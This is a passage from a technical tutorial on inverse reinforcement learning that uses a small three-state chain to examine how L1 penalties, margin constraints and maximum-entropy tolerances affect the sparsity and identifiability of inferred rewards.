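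The published code treats the result as zero if the objective is within a millionth of zero. It also declares λ as an adjustable parameter in CVXPY, so the software does not have to rebuild the problem for each new value of λ. This saves time when there are many states.

A single linear program can replace the search. It maximises the summed margin over rewards that satisfy the optimality constraints and have an L1 norm of at most 1. The maximum is λ0, and the reward that achieves it has the best ratio. On the chain, this reward is (0, 0, 1), with a summed margin of 3.

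### The best ratio is not the sparsest reward

Zhu and colleagues' tuning procedure finds the reward with the most margin per unit of L1 norm, which is not necessarily the reward with "maximum sparsity", as they describe it. Close to λ0, any reward with a lower ratio has a negative objective, so only the rewards with the best ratio remain, however many nonzero entries they have.

In the chain, those two goals happen to coincide, but they differ once the observer penalises state 2 at a quarter of the rate. Bisection then returns (0, −1, 1), although (0, 0, 1) has fewer nonzero entries and makes the expert's action strictly best everywhere. Lowering λ does not help, because the reward in state 2 stays nonzero at every λ below the threshold.

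Ties make the result even less sparse. Suppose the expert moves to X rather than Y from states A and B, with no conflicting third state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the summed margin is 4R_X − 4R_Y. A reward of 1 in X, a reward of −1 in Y, and the two together all have a margin-to-L1-norm ratio of 4. Just below λ = 4, each unit of reward magnitude adds slightly more to the margin than to the penalty, so the program fills both entries up to the bound. Among rewards tied for the best ratio, it selects the one with the largest L1 norm. No penalty weight below 4 gives a one-entry reward, although one entry would be enough.

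An observer who wants the fewest nonzero entries would have to search over sets of states, which the L1 norm was meant to avoid. On small problems, it takes little computation to remove one nonzero entry at a time from the solution and test whether the remaining reward still satisfies the constraints with a positive margin in every state.

### What the tuning code adds

The tuning code in Zhu and colleagues' appendix adds the search for λ and also changes a constraint. The main program allows rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, but the tuning code requires R ≥ 0. On the chain, this requirement gives (0, 0, 1) even without a penalty, so someone who ran the code there might credit the L1 penalty with a sparse answer that came entirely from excluding negative rewards.

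The requirement has a more serious effect when the expert is avoiding something. Suppose that in each of three states, A, B and C, the expert can move either to a separate safe state or to a shared dangerous state, Y, and then stays there permanently. The expert always chooses the safe state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the summed margin is twice the total reward in the three safe states minus six times the reward in Y.

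If negative rewards are allowed, the threshold λ0 is 6. Just below it, the program returns a single nonzero entry, −Rmax in Y, so the expert appears to be avoiding one danger. Under R ≥ 0, the program gives Y zero, the lowest reward allowed, and λ0 falls to 2. Just below that, the program returns Rmax in all three safe states, so the expert appears to have three goals.

The tuned value also does not carry over to the main program. The sparsest setting the tuning code can find here is a λ just below 2, but in the main program the same λ gives four nonzero entries, one for each safe state and one for Y. An observer should tune λ with the same bounds as the final reward, and should require non-negative rewards only if they have a reason to believe the true rewards are non-negative.

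### Choosing λ by prediction

Another way to choose λ is to pick the value whose reward best predicts behaviour not used to fit it. This is the usual method in regression, where people fit the model on part of the data and choose the penalty weight with the smallest error on the rest.

Agreement with the behaviour used for fitting cannot guide the choice of λ, because the optimality constraints guarantee it for every λ, apart from ties. This applies to the 94% agreement that Zhu and colleagues report on the 16×16 grid.

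Setting aside some states is awkward in the version of the program that assumes a complete policy, because computing the value of the expert's actions in one state requires knowing what the expert does in the states that follow. A more natural choice is to set aside a second environment with observations of the same expert. In the chain, this could be the version with a wall between states 2 and 3, with the expert starting in state 2.

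The chain has only three nonzero candidates, so testing λ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 covers all of them. In any linear program of this kind, the solution changes at only a finite number of λ values, so one test between each adjacent pair is enough. With the wall in place, the expert should keep pressing right to stay out of state 1 under (−1, 0, 1), while left and right are equally good under the other two rewards.

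If the expert keeps pressing right, a λ between 1 and 2 predicts best. Bisection would have settled just below 3 and returned (0, 0, 1), which makes no prediction. If the expert goes left and settles in state 1, the test rules out (−1, 0, 1), but none of the remaining candidates predicts the move. No value of λ gives state 1 a higher reward than state 2, so the problem is the objective, and more tuning won't help. The observer would do better to add the new behaviour to the program as another set of optimality constraints.

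The scoring has to handle ties, or the zero reward can get a high score by luck. One fair method splits the credit equally among tied actions, so the zero reward scores one half when there are two actions.

Bisection needs no extra data and gives everyone the same λ for the same problem, which makes results easier to reproduce. But it assumes that the reward with the most margin per unit is the right one. If a second set of observations is available, it is better to choose λ by how well the resulting reward predicts them, because this tests that assumption.

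### When every λ gives zero

Sometimes no choice of λ works. When the expert's choices conflict, as with X and Y or in a recording where the expert pursues several goals in turn, λ0 can be 0, in which case any positive penalty weight gives the zero reward. At λ = 0, the zero reward ties with every other reward that satisfies the constraints.

The published tuning code does not handle this case. Its loop can end only after a nonzero result, and each zero result lowers the upper limit, so the search never ends. A limit on the number of steps would fix this. Reaching that limit would mean that either the starting interval lies entirely above λ0 or the expert's behaviour leaves no reward with a positive summed margin.

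Inconsistent data can also produce a nonzero answer, which can be worse than zero. Suppose the expert in the chain still goes right from states 1 and 2, but the observer mistakenly records a left move in state 3. The constraints now require state 2 to be at least as good as state 3, which rules out (0, 0, 1). The visit effects become about (−2, 1.33, 0.67), and for λ just below the new threshold of 2, the program returns (−1, 0, 0). One wrong entry makes an expert who seeks state 3 look like one who avoids state 1, and changing λ can't correct the error.

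Ng and Russell anticipated some of this difficulty. According to Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they planned future work on finding "locally consistent" rewards, which would explain behaviour in one region when no single reward explains all of it. Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to time by cutting the snake's recording into segments and including only the visited states in each program.

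Some actions lead to states that have been left out of the program. If such an action also has some chance of reaching a visited state, Zhu and colleagues rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Otherwise, they treat the action as leaving the agent where it is.

If a segment of the chain has the expert start in state 2 and go to state 3, state 1 drops out, and going left from state 2 means staying there. The visit effects for states 2 and 3 are (−2, 2), so the threshold is 2, compared with 3 for the whole chain. A penalty weight of 2.5 would give (0, 0, 1) on the whole chain and zero on this segment. Each segment has its own threshold λ0, so an observer who uses one λ for all segments should check that none returned zero only because its threshold was lower. This segment also contains no evidence about state 1, because the program compares going right with staying in state 2,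 not with going back to state 1.

Zhu and colleagues report that 94% of the snake's 2,022 observed actions matched the best action under the estimated reward. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a snake that has to go both up and right to reach its target can often do so in either order. As on the 16×16 grid, though, the score covers the same actions the program used to estimate the rewards.

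Outside a simulation, the observer also has to find the cuts between segments. Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting abrupt changes in the recording or fitting a model with hidden goals. The number of cuts then matters as much as λ, because the L1 penalty applies within each segment and does not limit the number of segments. With enough cuts, an observer could explain any recording by making each segment one move long and inferring that the expert wanted to be wherever it went next.

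## Excluding the zero reward by constraint

In the penalised program, the zero reward always satisfies the constraints, and the program avoids returning it only if λ is small enough. Komanduru and Honorio rule it out directly. They require the expert's action to beat every alternative by at least 1 in every state, and then look for the smallest reward that achieves this:

minimise ‖R‖₁

subject to [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R]ᵢ ≥ 1 for every state i and every alternative action a.

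The zero reward, like any other constant reward, makes every margin 0 and so violates the constraints. The observer doesn't need λ, because the objective has no margin term to trade off against the norm. Rmax is unnecessary too, since minimising the norm keeps the reward finite. The required margin of 1 only sets the scale, and requiring 10 instead would multiply the solution by 10.

Komanduru and Honorio describe this as a support vector machine, a method that finds the plane that best separates groups of points. Theirs has a hard margin, which means the solution may not violate any constraint, even slightly.

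### The chain needs two nonzero entries

For the three-state chain, the constraints are:

- State 1: −R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3 ≥ 1
- State 2: −R1 − 0.5R2 + 1.5R3 ≥ 1
- State 3: −R2 + R3 ≥ 1

The solution is (−0.5, 0, 1), with an L1 norm of 1.5. The table compares it with the three nonzero rewards that the penalised program returned, each rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1.

| Reward | Margin in state 1 | Margin in state 2 | Margin in state 3 | L1 norm |
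|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Adding the constraint for state 1 to half the constraint for state 3 shows that no smaller reward works. The R2 terms cancel, leaving −R1 + R3 ≥ 1.5. Since −R1 + R3 is never larger than |R1| + |R3|, every reward that satisfies the constraints has a norm of at least 1.5. The multipliers on the constraints, (1, 0, 0.5), are the dual weights, which most solvers report along with the solution. Because the weight for state 1 is 1, raising the required margin there slightly would increase the minimum norm by the same amount. A slight increase in state 2, where the weight is 0, would leave the minimum norm unchanged.

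The reward (0, 0, 2) also satisfies the constraints with a single nonzero entry, but its norm is larger. Each unit of reward in state 3 adds only 0.5 to the margin in state 1, while each unit of negative reward in state 1 adds 1, so the smallest-norm solution uses both. Just below λ0, the penalised program maximises the summed margin per unit of reward and returns (0, 0, 1). The hard-margin program maximises the smallest margin per unit of reward, which requires a second nonzero entry on the chain.

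The extra entry in (−0.5, 0, 1) implies that the expert prefers state 2 to state 1 and would keep pressing right even if a wall separated states 2 and 3. The observed behaviour doesn't support this preference, because (0, 0, 2) explains the same actions without it.

Minimising the norm also fixes the reward's additive constant, which behaviour leaves undetermined because adding the same number to every state's reward changes no margin. If more than half the entries were positive, subtracting a little from every entry would reduce the norm, and the reverse holds if more than half were negative. Zero is therefore always a median of the solution. This is a sensible choice when most states have the same true reward, and it can then produce many zeros. If the true rewards all differ, a zero marks a state with a middling reward rather than one the expert is indifferent to.

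### How much estimation error the program tolerates

So far, the observer has known the transition probabilities exactly. Komanduru and Honorio designed their program for an observer who estimates them from samples, so every coefficient in the constraints is slightly wrong. They wanted to guarantee that the expert's policy would still be optimal under the estimated reward and the true transitions.

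The guarantee depends on a number β > 0. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R* with an L1 norm of 1 gives a margin of at least β against every alternative in every state. The largest possible β is 1 divided by the norm of the hard-margin solution. For the chain, it is 1/1.5, or 2/3.

Suppose that no estimated coefficient is off by more than ε. The argument then has three steps:

1. An error of at most ε in each coefficient changes the margin of a reward R by at most ε‖R‖₁. The program's solution R̂ has estimated margins of at least 1, so its true margins are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.
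2. The reward R* has true margins of at least β, so its estimated margins are at least β − ε. If ε is below β, dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints and has a norm of 1/(β − ε). Since R̂ has the smallest norm of all such rewards, ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
3. Combining the two, the true margins are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2.

On the chain, every coefficient could therefore be wrong by up to 1/3. With errors of 0.3, the guaranteed margin would be about 0.18.

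The first step is also useful by itself, because the observer usually doesn't know β but can compute the norm of the solution. If ‖R̂‖₁ is below 1/ε, the true margins are positive. Komanduru and Honorio suggest this check when nobody knows whether the problem is separable. For example, if an observer got (−0.5, 0, 1) from estimated transitions, the norm would be 1.5, so the true margins would be positive for any error ε below 2/3.

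The proof doesn't use the number of nonzero entries, so the guarantee would be just as strong for a reward that is nonzero everywhere. The L1 norm serves to limit the effect of errors spread over all the coefficients. Minimising the Euclidean norm would give a similar guarantee, with the error in each row measured by its Euclidean length.

### The number of samples

To turn the allowed error into a number of samples, Komanduru and Honorio follow errors in the transition probabilities through the matrix inverse. With N states and k actions, the expert's policy stays optimal with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

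m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × [((N − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4Nk/δ).

Here α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the starting state. For a fixed discount factor and α, the bound grows as N² log(Nk)/β². The published version replaces N in the squared bracket with d, the largest number of states that any action can lead to from one state. This makes the bound much smaller on a grid, where d might be 4 or 5 while N is in the hundreds.

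The bound is very cautious. On the chain, α is zero because no state leads to all three states in one step, so the formula doesn't apply. A variant of the argument for an observer who can start in any state would require about 6,300 tries of each action in each state for 95% confidence, even with the smaller d, although one try of each would be enough because the chain's moves are deterministic. For five states with d = 5 and β held fixed, raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 70,000.

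In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) study the minimum number of samples needed to recover a correct reward. They construct a family of problems with similar transition probabilities, each of which requires a different reward. When the samples don't show which problem produced them, any method will often choose the wrong reward. For this family, every method fails at least half the time if the number of samples is below a limit of order log N/(N²β²).

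Both limits grow as 1/β², so a small β makes the problem hard for every method. Their dependence on the number of states, N, differs by a factor of roughly N⁴. For seven states, seven actions and β = 0.0032, the formula for the lower limit gives about 370 samples, while N² log(Nk)/β² is about 19 million.

### What the experiments measured

Komanduru and Honorio compared their program with Ng and Russell's on random problems with a discount factor of 0.1. They ran 30 problems with five states and five actions, 30 with seven of each, and 20 with ten of each. In most runs, each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability. For another set of five-state runs, they drew the transition probabilities uniformly. Both programs received the expert's exact policy and the same transition probabilities, estimated from trajectories with randomly chosen actions.

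A trial counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal for the estimated reward under the true transitions. With β at about 0.0032, the hard-margin program succeeded in almost every trial once the number of samples exceeded a threshold on the order of N² log(Nk)/β², which is about 8 million for five states. Ng and Russell's program did much worse, as did three other methods that the published version adds to the seven-state comparison.

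The likely reason is that Ng and Russell's program requires no margin, so it accepts a reward under which an alternative is exactly as good as the expert's action. Such ties are common because linear programs tend to have their solutions at corners of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with equality. A tie under the estimated transitions can easily become a small advantage for the alternative under the true ones, and one such reversal makes the whole trial a failure. With a required margin of 1, the expert's action can remain better despite small errors in the estimated transitions.

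Komanduru and Honorio generated random transitions, designated one action as the expert's choice in every state, and checked that the problem was separable. The experiments had no hidden true reward, so they don't test whether the programs can recover one. The score also doesn't depend on how many entries are nonzero, so the results are not evidence for sparsity.

The zero reward would always pass this test. If the observer had set λ above λ0, Ng and Russell's program would have returned the zero reward and scored 100%. A stricter test would require a positive margin under the true transitions. It would reject the zero reward and reveal ties.

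The discount factor of 0.1 is another limitation. A reward two steps away counts for only 1% of its value, so the experiments mostly test whether the program can compare immediate consequences. They don't show how it would perform on tasks where the expert plans many steps ahead.

### Three geometric cases, corrected

Whether a margin is possible at all depends on the geometry of the constraints. Each constraint has a row of coefficients, which can be drawn as a point in N-dimensional space. A reward makes the expert optimal if all these points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three cases, based on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points:

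- If the origin is inside the hull, no nonzero reward makes the expert's policy optimal.
- If the origin is on the boundary, some nonzero rewards make it optimal, but none makes it strictly better than every alternative.
- If the origin is outside, infinitely many rewards make it optimal, and some make it strictly better.

The first case can't arise when rewards depend only on the state, because a nonzero constant reward always fits. Geometrically, all the points lie in a flat slice of the space, so any shape they form has no interior.

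The classification works if "inside" means inside the hull relative to the slice. When the origin is inside in this sense, only constant rewards make the expert optimal. For the earlier two-state agent that always stays, with a discount factor of 0.5, the constraints have coefficients (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The origin is halfway between them, so it is inside the hull under this definition, but the original wording puts it on the boundary.

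Komanduru and Honorio exclude boundary cases because a tiny estimation error can move the origin to either side of the boundary. If the error leaves only constant rewards, the hard-margin program has no solution.

### When the hard margin is impossible

The simplest way to make the program infeasible is to include two actions that do the same thing. If the chain had a third action identical to right, its constraint would be 0 ≥ 1. Komanduru and Honorio assume that no row of coefficients is all zeros, which excludes duplicates, but duplicates are common in grids with walls. In the upper-right corner of the 5×5 grid, moving up and moving right both hit a wall. If hitting a wall leaves the agent in place, the two actions are identical there, and the program has no solution until the observer removes that comparison.

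Conflicting choices also make the program infeasible. In the earlier example with X and Y, V(X) would have to exceed V(Y) by 1 and V(Y) would have to exceed V(X) by 1. The penalised program returns zero here, which an observer could mistake for the effect of too large a λ. Infeasibility is more informative because it shows that no reward makes all the expert's actions strictly best.

Ties under the true reward are more dangerous when they don't make the program infeasible. Suppose the expert can reach a goal equally well through A or B and happens to take A. The constraint becomes R_A − R_B ≥ 1, which the program can satisfy only by giving A a higher reward than B, even though the expert's choice was arbitrary.

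Recording errors can have similar results. If the observer of the chain mistakenly records a left move in state 3, the program is still feasible and returns (−1, 1.5, 0), so the expert appears to be seeking state 2. The norm rises from 1.5 to 2.5, but an observer who has only the faulty recording cannot detect the increase.

In continuous state spaces, a margin everywhere is even harder to achieve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) writes the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and minimises the L1 norm of the weights. It requires a margin of 1 at a finite set of points. If every state is within c of one of these points, and the margin of a reward with norm 1 changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, then β − cρ replaces β in the sample bound. With k basis functions, the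 bound is of order k² log(k)/(β − cρ)².

Dexter and colleagues tested the program on random problems with polynomial transitions. In 240 trials on one problem with three actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and 1/β = 26.5, the failure rate fell with the number of samples in the way the bound predicts. β also strongly affected how many samples the program needed.

For convenience, they assume that the expert takes the same action everywhere. This is a restriction on a continuous line with smooth transitions, though not in a finite problem. If the expert goes left in one region and right in the next, the advantage of one action over the other changes continuously and must be zero at the border. No reward can keep the margin above a fixed positive value near that border, so β is zero. The program might still find a solution if none of the checked points is too close to the border, but the guarantee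 no longer applies.

Sparsity also has a different meaning here because each feature is a wave. A single nonzero weight can produce a reward that varies across the whole state space, while a reward confined to a small region may need many nonzero weights.

### Other ways to fix the scale

Requiring ‖R‖₁ = 1 would exclude the zero reward, but a linear program can't handle this constraint because the set of rewards that satisfy it isn't convex. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) both satisfy it, but their midpoint is zero. Researchers have used several convex alternatives.

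Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require the feature weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. These weights form a simplex that doesn't contain the zero vector. Every vector in the simplex has an L1 norm of 1, so an L1 penalty would subtract the same λ from every candidate's score and not affect the choice.

In the chain, for non-negative state rewards that sum to 1, the smallest margin can be at most 0.5. Both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.25, 0.75) achieve this, and no value of λ would favour the sparser one. A simplex can still produce sparse answers, because each corner puts all the weight on one feature and linear objectives tend to have their optimum at a corner. But Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies them by positive factors, shifting weight towards features on which the learner falls short of the expert.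 Because the factors are positive, no weight ever becomes exactly zero.

The simplex also requires the observer to know whether each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire show how to remove this requirement by adding a negated copy of every feature, plus one feature that is always zero. This allows the zero reward again, since the program can put all the weight on the zero feature or split it equally between a feature and its negation.

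With a separate reward for each state, non-negativity doesn't rule out any behaviour, because adding a constant makes any reward non-negative. But the shift can make the reward less sparse. A penalty in one state, (−1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) after shifting and rescaling. Kim and colleagues, who use the simplex for rewards on pairs of states and actions, point out that the average reward is 1 divided by the number of pairs, so it shrinks as the problem grows, and any allowance for a slightly suboptimal expert has to shrink with it.

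Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector to 1 and maximise the expert's smallest advantage over a collection of other policies. The zero vector is allowed, but its advantage is 0, so it is not optimal whenever some other weight vector gives the expert a positive advantage over every policy in the collection. The best vector then has length exactly 1. Because the limit on length is quadratic rather than linear, finding the weights takes a quadratic program.

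A Euclidean ball has no corners, so constraining the weights to one rarely produces exact zeros. If the chain has two features and the only comparison policy always goes left, the expert's advantage is 1.5w1 + 0.5w2. The weights of Euclidean norm 1 that maximize it are about (0.95, 0.32), while a limit of 1 on the L1 norm would give (1, 0). Exact zeros are also absent when each state of the chain has its own reward and the Euclidean norm replaces the L1 norm in the hard-margin program. The solution is then about (−0.67, −0.17, 0.83), which has a mean of zero, whereas the L1 solution has a median of zero.

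Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights have an L1 norm of at most 1, but only to keep rewards between −1 and 1. Their algorithm instead limits the Euclidean norm of the weights, and they say that it does not necessarily recover the true reward. They wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert, which is possible without knowing which features matter.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* fixes the total disadvantage of actions instead of the size of the reward. It works with costs, and an action's disadvantage is how much more it costs than acting optimally. The disadvantages, summed over all states and actions, must equal 1. Under a constant cost every disadvantage is 0, so the constraint excludes every constant. The simplex and the Euclidean limit still allow a constant reward when each state has its own reward.

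The constraint fully excludes the zero cost only when the optimality conditions hold exactly. The program allows these conditions to be violated and minimises the violation. A zero cost can satisfy the relaxed conditions if the value function is wrong by a suitable constant, so it remains feasible, but with a nonzero violation. A large remaining violation is therefore a warning sign, which the paper interprets as a need for more basis functions.

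The paper also limits the L1 norm of the cost weights to a number θ. It gives three reasons: the limit encourages sparse and therefore simple costs, it can reduce the number of sampled constraints the program needs, and it keeps the program linear. But choosing θ raises the same problem as choosing a penalty weight. If θ is too small, no cost can meet the scale requirement, and if θ is so large that the solution never reaches it, the limit doesn't encourage zeros. The paper's approximation guarantee improves as θ and the number of basis functions grow, so the settings that strengthen the guarantee also reduce the pressure on the weights to be sparse.

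## Penalising feature weights when behaviour is noisy

The programs so far require the expert's action to be at least as good as every alternative in every state. Real experts make mistakes, and a single wrong entry in the chain changed the inferred goal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes only that better trajectories are more likely. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its total reward, so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

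Suppose an observer records 25 trips in the three-state chain. Each trip starts in state 1 and lasts two moves, and its total reward is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in the two states it reaches.

| Trip | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
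| Left, left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over recorded trips | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.64 | – |
| Average if all four trips are equally likely | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |

Under the reward (−1, 0, 0), the four trips have total rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −2, which gives them probabilities of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* derives that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a feature's weight is the feature's observed average minus the average the model predicts, so the two averages are equal for every feature at the best weights. The reward (−1.39, 0, 0) achieves this because each move then goes left 20% of the time.

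Arora and Doshi describe another way to reach the same answer, which is to choose the highest-entropy probability distribution over trajectories that matches the observed averages. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce this matching. Matching is a sensible goal because a policy with the expert's feature expectations earns as much as the expert under any weighted sum of those features, including the true reward.

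The simple formula is safe only when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the chain. When chance affects where the agent lands, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain outcomes, even risky ones. In that case, Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

### The zero reward becomes a prediction

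Under the earlier optimality constraints, the zero reward was consistent with any behaviour. Under the noisy model, it predicts that all four trips are equally likely, which does not match the recordings. The 25 recorded trips are about 15,000 times as likely under (−1.39, 0, 0) as under the zero reward. Constant rewards fit no better than zero, because every trip reaches two states and so gets the same total. The observer can therefore exclude these rewards without requiring a margin or fixing the norm.

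The size of the reward also becomes meaningful, because it determines how consistently the expert chooses well. Doubling (−1.39, 0, 0) would lower the predicted share of left moves from 20% to about 6%. In the linear program, by contrast, Rmax set the size of the reward.

If the expert made no mistakes and moved right twice on all 25 trips, making the weight on state 1 more negative would always raise the likelihood, so no finite weight would be best. Adding a penalty on the weights gives a finite optimum.

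### The penalty as a tolerance

With an L1 penalty, the observer maximises

average log-likelihood per trip − Σⱼ βⱼ|wⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the penalty per unit of weight on feature j. (It has no connection with the β in Komanduru and Honorio's sample bound.) At the best weights, no small change can help, which leaves three possibilities for each feature:

- If wⱼ is positive, the predicted average is exactly βⱼ below the observed one.
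- If wⱼ is negative, the predicted average is exactly βⱼ above the observed one.
- If wⱼ is zero, the two averages differ by at most βⱼ.

The penalised model therefore misses each observed average by at most βⱼ. It also has the highest entropy of all the distributions that stay within those tolerances. To see why, call the model p and let q be any other distribution within the tolerances. Writing out the two entropies gives

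H(p) − H(q) = D(q‖p) + Σⱼ wⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ),

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the averages of feature j, and D(q‖p) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far q is from p that is never negative. If wⱼ is positive, pⱼ is already at the lowest value the tolerance allows, so qⱼ − pⱼ is zero or more. If wⱼ is negative, pⱼ is at the highest allowed value and the difference is zero or less. Every term on the right is therefore at least zero, and q cannot have a higher entropy than p.

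This equivalence comes from density estimation, the task of inferring a probability distribution from samples. In *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004), Dudík, Phillips and Schapire analysed the loosened problem and applied it to mapping where species live. In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (2007), they credit Kazama and Tsujii (2003) with the link between tolerances and the L1 penalty.

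In the chain, a penalty of 0.2 on every weight gives weights of (−0.85, 0, 0). The model goes left 30% of the time, so it predicts 0.6 visits to state 1, exactly 0.2 above the observed 0.4. It predicts 0.91 visits to state 2 and 0.49 to state 3, compared with observed averages of 0.96 and 0.64. Both differences are less than 0.2, so the weights on these states stay at zero. A small positive weight on state 3 would raise the log-likelihood by 0.15 per unit of weight but increase the penalty by 0.2 per unit.

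A zero weight therefore means that the other features already predict this one closely enough, not that the expert is indifferent to it. The expert in the example might well be heading for state 3, even though avoiding state 1 predicts most arrivals there.

Dudík and colleagues point out that, if the best weights are unique, a zero weight stays at zero when the penalties or the observed averages change slightly, unless it is right at its tolerance.

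### The penalty that removes every feature

All the weights vanish when the zero reward already predicts every average within its tolerance. If every feature has the same penalty β, this happens when

β ≥ maxⱼ |observed average of feature j − its average under the zero reward|.

In the chain, the differences are −0.6, 0.21 and 0.39, so the threshold is 0.6. This formula is exact, unlike the one for λmax in the linear program, because there are no optimality constraints to satisfy.

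Below the threshold, the weight on state 1 grows gradually in magnitude. It is −0.20 at β = 0.5, −0.41 at 0.4 and −0.85 at 0.2, and it approaches −1.39 as the penalty approaches zero. The weights on states 2 and 3 stay at zero throughout. In the linear program, the reward instead jumped straight from zero to the bound.

The tolerance also suggests how to choose the penalty, since an average over a few recordings will differ from the expert's true average by chance. For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m independent recordings, Dudík and colleagues use

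β = √(ln(2n/δ)/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed average is then within β of the true one. Going from 10 features to 1,000 raises β by only a third when δ is 0.05. Their guarantee for L1 therefore worsens with the square root of log n when the extra features are irrelevant, while the one for the Euclidean norm can worsen with the square root of n. Both guarantees concern how well the model predicts new samples, not whether the features it keeps are the ones the expert cares about.

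### Early uses in robotics

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) brought loosened matching into inverse reinforcement learning. Its method finds the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to a baseline policy while matching the expert's feature totals within tolerances εᵢ. Solving this problem again leads to an L1 penalty, Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|, where θᵢ is the weight of feature i. A zero reward now predicts the baseline policy's behaviour, so the weights are all zero when the baseline is already within every tolerance. The penalty also limits how far the learned behaviour's expected return can differ from the expert's.

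Their method estimates the slope of the objective from sampled trajectories, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. They tested it on three tasks, with 10 demonstrations in each:

- On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and five actions, the method learned a reward close to the true one, as did a maximum-entropy method that estimated the transitions first. The reward had three features: reaching the finish line, leaving the track, and a constant.
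- On a 50×50 grid, the true reward was 1 at the goal and −1 in about a third of the other squares. The method learned a similar reward from only 10 additional sampled trajectories, while the maximum-entropy method missed the goal's reward and earned an average of zero.
- In ball-in-a-cup, a player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward had 29 features, such as positions and velocities, each split over 10 time windows, for a total of 290. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policy found with the learned reward caught the ball every time, averaged over three runs.

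Ball-in-a-cup is the only task with enough features for selection to matter. Boularias and colleagues don't compare the penalised method with an unpenalised version or count the nonzero weights, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped. One of the features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which is also how they measured success. The policy search started from slightly altered human movements, so the reward had to guide only a local correction.

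The tolerances may also have been very loose. Boularias and colleagues set each εᵢ from the number of demonstrations, the length of a trajectory and the range of the feature. They do not give the confidence level they used, but at 95%, their formula gives a tolerance of about 13 for a feature between 0 and 1 on the racetrack, with 40 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The discounted total of such a feature is at most about 34.

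In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues added an L1 penalty to select features. Their path-integral method requires each demonstration to be only locally optimal. They used it to learn how a robot arm should choose among the joint positions that put its hand in the same place, then to learn a cost for whole grasping and manipulation movements. They report that the method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

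The method samples trajectories around each demonstration and looks for weights that make the demonstration likely compared with those samples. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015), in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, explain that the original version used a solver designed for L1 penalties, which searches among weights with a fixed pattern of signs before moving to another pattern. The choice of solver affects which features are selected. Boularias and colleagues used subgradient ascent, which steps along a slope of the objective and tends to leave unneeded weights close to zero but not exactly zero, so the observer has to pick a cutoff.

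Mainprice and colleagues dropped the penalty when they applied the method to two people working at the same table. Of their 24 features, 16 were distances between the two people's bodies and eight were properties of the movement, such as speed and jerk. They cut seven reaching motions into 33 demonstrations and found the weights "sparse enough" without a penalty.

Predicting each motion from weights learned on the other six gave an average error in joint positions of 31.0, compared with 34.1 for a rule that ignored all 16 distances. Both figures are for movements planned once at the start. The small difference suggests that the distances added little for most of these motions.

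### Current uses

L1 penalties still appear in maximum-entropy methods, though not always to make the final reward sparse. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) learns costs for robot movements by repeatedly adjusting the weights and generating a new trajectory. It applies an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a squared penalty, to the change in the weights at each step. This favours changing a few weights at a time rather than ending with few features. All weights start at 0.01, so a feature whose weight never changes ends at 0.01 instead of zero.

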